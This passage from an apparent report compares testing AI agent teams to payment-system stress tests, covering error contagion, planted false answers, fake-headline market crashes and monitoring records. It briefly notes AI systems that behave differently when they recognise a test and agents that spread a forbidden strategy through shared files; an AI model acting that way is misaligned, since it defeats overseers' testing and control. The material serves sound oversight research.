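Testing B and C separately would give 40% in every row, so a firm can learn whether a second opinion is useful only by testing both on the same errors. Disagreements are a visible warning sign, but they become rarer as the misses become more alike. If a help desk's agents never disagree, they might be very accurate, or they might miss the same errors.

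*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters was equally correlated, the correlation was about 0.68. At that level, D would act on the error in about 32% of cases, twice as often as if the agents were independent. The 32% is only an illustration, because forecasting is a different task from diagnosing a computer problem.

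The more basic difference is that banks split a shortage between them, while each agent that reads a false report receives the whole error. Cedar's $8 million shortage became a loss of $7 million for Ash and $1 million for Birch, but B and C each receive all of A's false report. If a third agent also read it, the error reaching B and C would be no smaller.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Using 36 invented questions, they planted a false answer at one copy and varied how many others read it.

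| Agents that read the false answer | Average number that adopted it | Share that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

If the error had been diluted like a loss, the share would have fallen as the number of readers rose. But the design largely determined this result. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and for the false answer, and the model followed the scores exactly in all 420 decisions. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of copying but gives little evidence of how easily a false claim persuades an agent in ordinary work.

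### Which parts of the payment test carry over

| Part of the payment test | Equivalent if an agent stops | Equivalent if an agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Netting | none | none, unless errors average out |
| Collateral | stored inputs, standby agents | spare review capacity |
| Failure threshold | how many tasks the reserve covers | a probability of adopting the error |
| End-of-day deadline | the time each task is due | none |
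| Full payment records | logs of which agent used which | logs of what each reader did with a message |
| Central operator | within one firm | within one firm |
| Emergency lending | replacement capacity | none until someone finds the error |

Netting has no equivalent among agents because one agent's output does not offset another's. If A also read B's diagnoses, each would still need the other's work in full. Loops are useful in payments because Ash can pay Birch with money that soon comes back. Among agents, a loop can return an error to the agent that made it, and that agent may take it as confirmation. Numerical errors sometimes cancel out, as the randomly biased posts did in the trading team, but two wrong diagnoses don't combine into a correct one. A test of agents therefore has to follow every link separately.

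Collateral carries over to agents better than capital does. A firm can count its stored inputs and standby agents in advance, much as a central bank counts pledged securities. The closest equivalent for errors is the spare time of human reviewers. Suppose A's false report affects 10 requests an hour, and B and C miss the error independently. They disagree on about five requests an hour, which go to a person. If that reviewer has time for only three, the queue grows by almost two an hour, as it can in a payment system. Such a reserve covers only one kind of harm, which is partly why agents have no equivalent of capital. A standby agent on the same model as A may also fail when A does, just as collateral issued by a bank can lose its value when that bank fails.

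The failure threshold depends on the kind of fault. Caccioli and colleagues describe a family of models in which a participant fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. D's fraction is one half for outages, because it stops if either B or C stops, and one for errors, because both must be wrong. Requiring B and C to agree therefore protects D from errors but makes it more vulnerable to outages. If D relied on B alone, it could work until 1 p.m., but it would act on the error 40% of the time. B and C have no fixed threshold for errors, because the same false report may mislead them on one request and not on the next. The firm has to use many runs to estimate how likely each is to be misled.

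A common deadline simplifies payment tests because every bank's position must balance at a known time. The help desk has deadlines for requests but not for errors, so whoever runs the test must decide how long to follow an error. Following it for longer will usually reveal more damage. Some actions have a natural cut-off, the moment after which nobody can reverse them, much like the point at which a payment becomes final.

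Incomplete records are a larger obstacle. A payment record contains all the information the payment test needs about the link between two banks. A log of agent activity can show that agent B opened agent A's report, but B may have ignored it. Reid and colleagues found that agents that interact through a shared document may leave no record of a link at all.

Within a firm, the software that runs the agents can act as the central operator, for example by holding back a message or refusing an action. Agents of different firms have no such operator between them, and a rule for the whole system may act too late. In a simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and the orders all arrived within one round of decisions. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large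 stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a headline. Controls on the agents themselves prevented the crashes. These were automatic halts that did not wait for the language model and hard loss limits enforced outside it.

When an agent stops, switching to a prepared replacement is the equivalent of emergency lending in a payment system. A spare copy of agent A could produce a new report within minutes. If A's report is wrong, the firm first has to discover the error, and a spare copy might repeat it.

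### Factories that lack parts

For stopped agents, a model of factories often fits better than a model of banks. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, simulated how failures spread among firms that supply each other. In the simplest version of such a model, a firm's output as a share of normal is

*output* = min<sub>k</sub> (*amount of essential input k available* ÷ *amount normally used*)

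A car maker that loses half its tyres can make half as many cars, and losing half its steel as well would not reduce output further. D's two inputs are the diagnoses from B and C, and losing either one reduces D's output to zero, as it should.

In Fialkowski and colleagues' full model, some inputs are not essential, and a firm can replace a failed supplier if that supplier had a small share of its market. The researchers applied the model to about 100,000 firms in Ecuador, using tax records from 2015. They compared the damage from joint failures with the damage from single ones:

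*amplification* = *production lost when the firms fail together* ÷ *sum of the losses when each fails alone*

The ratio was about 1 for most pairs of firms, but 257 for one pair. If those two firms had failed separately, the losses would have added up to 0.36% of the country's production. When they failed together, 94% was lost. Such extreme cases arose because customers could replace either supplier but not both.

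The same thing happens at the help desk if A has a standby. Stopping either one alone does no harm, so a test that stops one agent at a time would put the total damage at zero, even though stopping both halts the help desk.

Testing every pair of agents soon takes a very large number of runs. A firm with 200 agents has 19,900 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times would take almost two million runs. Random sampling is unlikely to find the worst pairs. In Ecuador, only 0.14% of two million randomly chosen pairs of firms had an amplification above 4, and none caused a severe disruption of the whole economy. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore started with the failure of 100 or 500 firms at once and narrowed each group down to the few whose joint failure mattered. They found 28 pairs that could each wipe out more than 90% of production, although none of the firms could wipe out more than 10%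 alone. A firm could search its AI agents for harmful pairs in the same way.

The comparison with factories has limits too. A supplier must share a limited stock of parts among its customers, while any number of agents can read the same report. A firm can also start another copy of an agent far more quickly than a car maker can find a new tyre factory, though this doesn't help if the fault lies in the model that all the copies share. The factory model also doesn't account for inputs that arrive on time but are wrong.

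### Errors that multiply

Models of epidemics suit wrong information better, because a person who passes on a disease does not have less of it afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee's branching number *β*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is the simplest version. If *β* is 0.8, one error leads to 0.8 further errors on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total, including the first, is

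1 + *β* + *β*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *β*) = 5

Niu and colleagues break the branching number into parts that a firm could try to measure. An agent in their model can be unaware of a false claim, have received it, be repeating it, or have rejected it. When all agents behave alike, a new error tends to grow if *R* is greater than 1, where

*R* = *q* · *τ* · *ρ*

Here *q* is the chance that an agent adopts a claim it receives, *τ* is the average number of times a misled agent sends the claim over each link before someone corrects it, and *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network. If every agent has the same number of two-way links, *ρ* equals that number.

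More links therefore help errors spread, but agents also need links to compare answers. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The table shows how those links affect outbreaks when *τ* is 0.12, where an outbreak means that at least seven agents repeat the false claim.

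| Chance of adopting the claim | Links per agent | *R* | Simulated chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

If agents adopt two thirds of false claims, no network in this example is both accurate enough and below the threshold. The example also treats the agents' errors as independent when they vote. If the errors are correlated, extra neighbours improve accuracy less but still help errors spread, so the range of safe designs is narrower than in the example.

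Extra links do not always spread errors further. If each agent sends a fixed number of messages and divides them among its neighbours, an extra neighbour weakens each link, and *R* no longer depends on the number of links. A router that passes each request to one of several specialists works roughly like this. However many specialists there are, an error in one request reaches only one of them, whereas an error in A's report reaches every agent that reads it.

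Neither version is much use for the four-agent help desk, because all its links run one way, so its spectral radius is zero. Multiplying the probabilities directly is easier in such a small network. The epidemic models are more useful for large networks whose agents exchange messages repeatedly.

### What an operator would have to record

Leytes's simulated banking system gives an idea of how much data such a test requires. Leytes generated seven tables: the attributes of vendors, banks and customers, the services that banks buy, the banks' debts to each other, 3,200 past incidents, and 158,400 hourly readings of banks' systems. A firm testing its own agents could not invent these. It would need at least the following:

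- a register of all agents, with the model and version each runs on, its tools and its permissions
- a log of who read which output and when, including shared files
- for each important claim, whether the reader used it, passed it on or rejected it
- for each agent, its essential inputs, the possible substitutes and how long it can work without them
- the rate at which each agent misses planted errors, and the rate at which pairs of agents miss the same ones
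- the review capacity available at each hour

Nagaraj and Lee suggest ranking the agents in the register by how independently they act, how much they can affect and how easily the firm can reverse their actions. They also warn that unused permissions may become active under stress. A test based only on last month's logs would miss these permissions, which resemble a credit line that a bank rarely uses and then draws in full just before it fails.

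Shared files need particular attention. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a forbidden strategy can outlast the decision that produced it if an agent writes it where others will read it. The paper treats the first error, its spread and the agents' recovery separately. A payment test usually assumes the first failure and measures only its spread, but a firm needs the rates of all three to estimate how often cascades will happen.

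For tests across several firms, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes measuring how similar each pair of AI models is, giving all the models the same extreme signal, and tracking the second-round effects of their reactions. Firms would have to disclose which models they use and how those models respond, information that payment systems never needed from banks.

Before the test starts, the operator must also decide when an agent counts as failed, how long to follow an error, and whether to discard or repair work that relied on the faulty output.

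Even a complete set of records may not predict behaviour in normal use. Nagaraj and Lee note that an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently during it, a problem that banks' old payment records do not have. To check the map, they propose that the firm estimate the total risk twice, once from the individual agents and once from a few measurements of the whole system. If the two estimates disagree, the map may be missing a link.

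### A trial with question-answering agents

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came close to running such a test in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They measured how each agent in a team responds to errors, then used those measurements to predict how much an error would change the team's final answer. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each team had one of six structures and ran on one of three Qwen models.

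The researchers ran each question twice, once normally and once with an injected error. Another AI model compared the two runs and scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error. For a single kind of error, the calculation is roughly

*change in output* = *agent's response* × Σ (*weight of each input* × *change in that input*)

Suppose an error changes A's report by 0.6, and B and C each pass on half of any change. Each of their diagnoses then changes by 0.3. If D gives each diagnosis a weight of one half and also passes on half of the change, its output changes by 0.15. The program repeats this calculation along every path through the team.

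The method was quite good at predicting which combinations of team and error would produce larger changes. The average rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the best of the simpler methods, which predicted the final change directly from the first one. The advantage was much smaller for the size of the change, where the average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Like many payment tests, it is therefore more useful for ranking dangers than for predicting losses. It also adds up the effects of different inputs, as the rule for banks does, so it can only approximate an agent like D that acts when two others agree.

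About 100 measurements per agent were enough for fairly stable estimates. These estimates varied only about a fifth as much as those from five measurements, and adding another 50 measurements improved them little. A small team could therefore afford the test, though a firm would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

The trial also compared shared errors with local ones. When all agents received the same false information, the share of correct answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, the share fell by about 2 to 4 points.

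Yu and colleagues then used the method in reverse, to find an agent they had disabled. The method identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. In a separate repair test, restoring the instructions of the agent it identified raised the team's accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% that an intact team achieved.

They also gave extra evidence from a search to the one agent that the method selected, which resembles targeted emergency lending. The extra evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. But the teams in that test had not received false information, so the result does not show that extra evidence would rescue a team during a cascade.

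The trial's measurements are its weakest part. The size of an error, unlike the size of a payment, is a matter of judgement. Yu and colleagues compared their AI judge's scores with those of two stronger models. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for invented claims, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison did not cover the earlier scoring method used for the predictions with the 0.84 correlation.
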